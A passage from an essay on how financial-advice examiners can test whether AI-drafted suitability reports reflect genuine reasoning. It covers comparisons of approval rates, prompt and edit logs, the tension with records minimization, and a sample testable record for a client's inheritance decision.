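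Approval rates can also differ between firms for good reasons. One adviser may specialise in clients with short life expectancies, who are more likely to benefit from a pension transfer. The examiner has to compare clients whose relevant circumstances are similar, and a small firm may have too few of them. An unusual rate can give the examiner a reason to investigate a firm, but it doesn't prove that the firm gave bad advice or show which clients received it.

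Comparing approval rates across firms fails if every firm makes the same mistake. If most firms bought recommendations from one supplier, their approval rates would agree even when the supplier's model gave bad advice to people saving for a house. The shared errors Kuhle describes would then affect the decisions as well as the reports. It would still help to check whether a single firm's advice changes with the client's circumstances, because that check doesn't depend on other firms being right.

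### Prompts, drafts and edit times

An adviser who uses a language model to write a report can leave a prompt, a first draft, a list of edits and a time for each step, while one who types it may leave only the report. Examiners could use these extra records to check whether the adviser tested the recommendation before making it or asked for a justification afterwards, which they could not tell from the finished reports about Mrs Khan.

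Suppose the log shows that one adviser entered the fund at 10:43, typed the prompt "Explain why this fund is suitable" at 10:44 and signed at 10:45. A second adviser asked at 10:43 for facts that would make the fund a bad idea, then called the client's mortgage lender, and entered the recommendation at 11:30. Even if their reports match word for word, an examiner would have good reason to trust the second recommendation more. The prompt was similarly revealing in the cancelled humanities grants case.

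The time someone spends editing a draft can also be informative, as it was on Freelancer.com. But advisers who knew that examiners looked at editing times could leave a draft open while they did something else. They could also write a revealing prompt on a personal phone and paste the result into the firm's system. A log kept by the software supplier would be harder to alter than the firm's own, but it would also miss anything done outside the system.

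Firms have reasons not to keep such logs. In *The Documentation Paradox*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Patrick Meson, a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, describes two pressures on companies: the law increasingly protects those that can produce good records of their diligence, and AI tools create further records that nobody decided to make. A meeting that once produced a page of approved minutes may now produce a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of actions, several drafts and a history of prompts.

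Opponents in a lawsuit can demand this material. A transcript may contradict the minutes or attribute a remark to the wrong person. If someone puts legal advice into a public chatbot, the company may lose its right to keep that advice confidential, and US courts have disagreed about when this happens. Deleting the records carelessly can also bring penalties.

Meson proposes "records minimization by design", in which a company decides in advance what counts as its official record, sets its tools to save less, and deletes transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed schedule. It would suspend deletion when it expected a lawsuit and keep everything the law requires. He insists that documenting less isn't the answer, and he warns against aggressive deletion, citing sanctions in *Epic Games v. Google* over auto-deleted chats. Alternatively, a named person could adopt an AI-written version as the official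 record and let the raw material expire. He likes this option because no second account would remain to contradict the official one.

An examiner needs a second account. If the firm deletes Mr Doyle's recording and the adviser's prompt after 30 days, the examiner has only the report and the form, and a model can improve the report at will. Some of Meson's concerns are still legitimate. Clients may not want a firm to keep a recording of their marital problems, and a casual remark can look damning out of context.

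His proposal covers only records that a company is free to delete, so regulators could resolve much of the conflict by changing what firms must keep. They could require the prompt, the first draft and the time of approval for each recommendation, and leave ordinary meetings alone. The Financial Ombudsman Service asked the FCA for clear expectations on record-keeping, and for firms to explain how AI contributed to an outcome. But examiners would also have to use the records, and few Medicare contractors used audit logs.

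### Rewriting Mrs Khan's report

An examiner can test almost nothing in Mrs Khan's machine-written reason, which was that her £20,000 inheritance had to outpace inflation through a long retirement. A testable version, with some invented details about her mortgage, could read as follows.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts and sources | Owes £18,000 at 1.9%, fixed for another 18 months, with a £540 charge for early repayment (lender's letter, 2 March). Doesn't expect to need the £20,000 for seven years (call recording, minute 14). |
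| Alternative rejected | Repaying the mortgage now. It would save at most £513 in interest before the fixed rate ends, which is less than the charge. |
| What would have changed the decision | A mortgage rate above 4%, or a need for the money within five years. |
| Next step | Review the mortgage one month before the fixed rate ends. |
| Time | An outside archive received this record on 4 March at 10:12. The firm bought the fund on 6 March at 15:40. |

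The record is short enough to read in a minute. It could stay in the firm's file while Mrs Khan received a simpler explanation, the separation CP26/10 proposed. The record also makes the advice easier to challenge. An examiner might ask why she shouldn't put the money in a savings account that pays more than 1.9% and repay the mortgage in 18 months. Brandes argues that a record of a bad decision can still be a good record if it lets a reader find the mistake.

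A language model could write every line of this table, but some lines are harder to fake than others when an examiner checks them. The mortgage details are hard to fake if the examiner asks the lender, but easy if the examiner accepts the firm's copy of the letter. The statement about seven years is hard to fake while the recording exists, but if the source were a typed meeting note, it could be invented in seconds.

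The rejected alternative is the easiest part of the file to fabricate. The arithmetic is correct whether the adviser did it before choosing the fund or asked a model for it afterwards. Only a log or a conversation with the adviser could help the examiner tell which happened.

The line about what would have changed the decision is just as easy to write for Mrs Khan alone, but it commits the firm to treating other clients by the same rule. An examiner can look for clients with mortgage rates above 4% and see whether the firm advised them to repay. If the firm made up the rule, it could keep up the claim only by applying the rule to real clients, which would make the rule true. An examiner can also check whether the promised review took place on time.

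A time stamp in the firm's own system is only another statement by the firm. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which one described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. An archive that the firm doesn't control would expose such changes. It would also rule out the possibility that somebody invented the reason after Mrs Khan complained, but not that the adviser invented it at 10:11 on 4 March, the day after choosing the fund.
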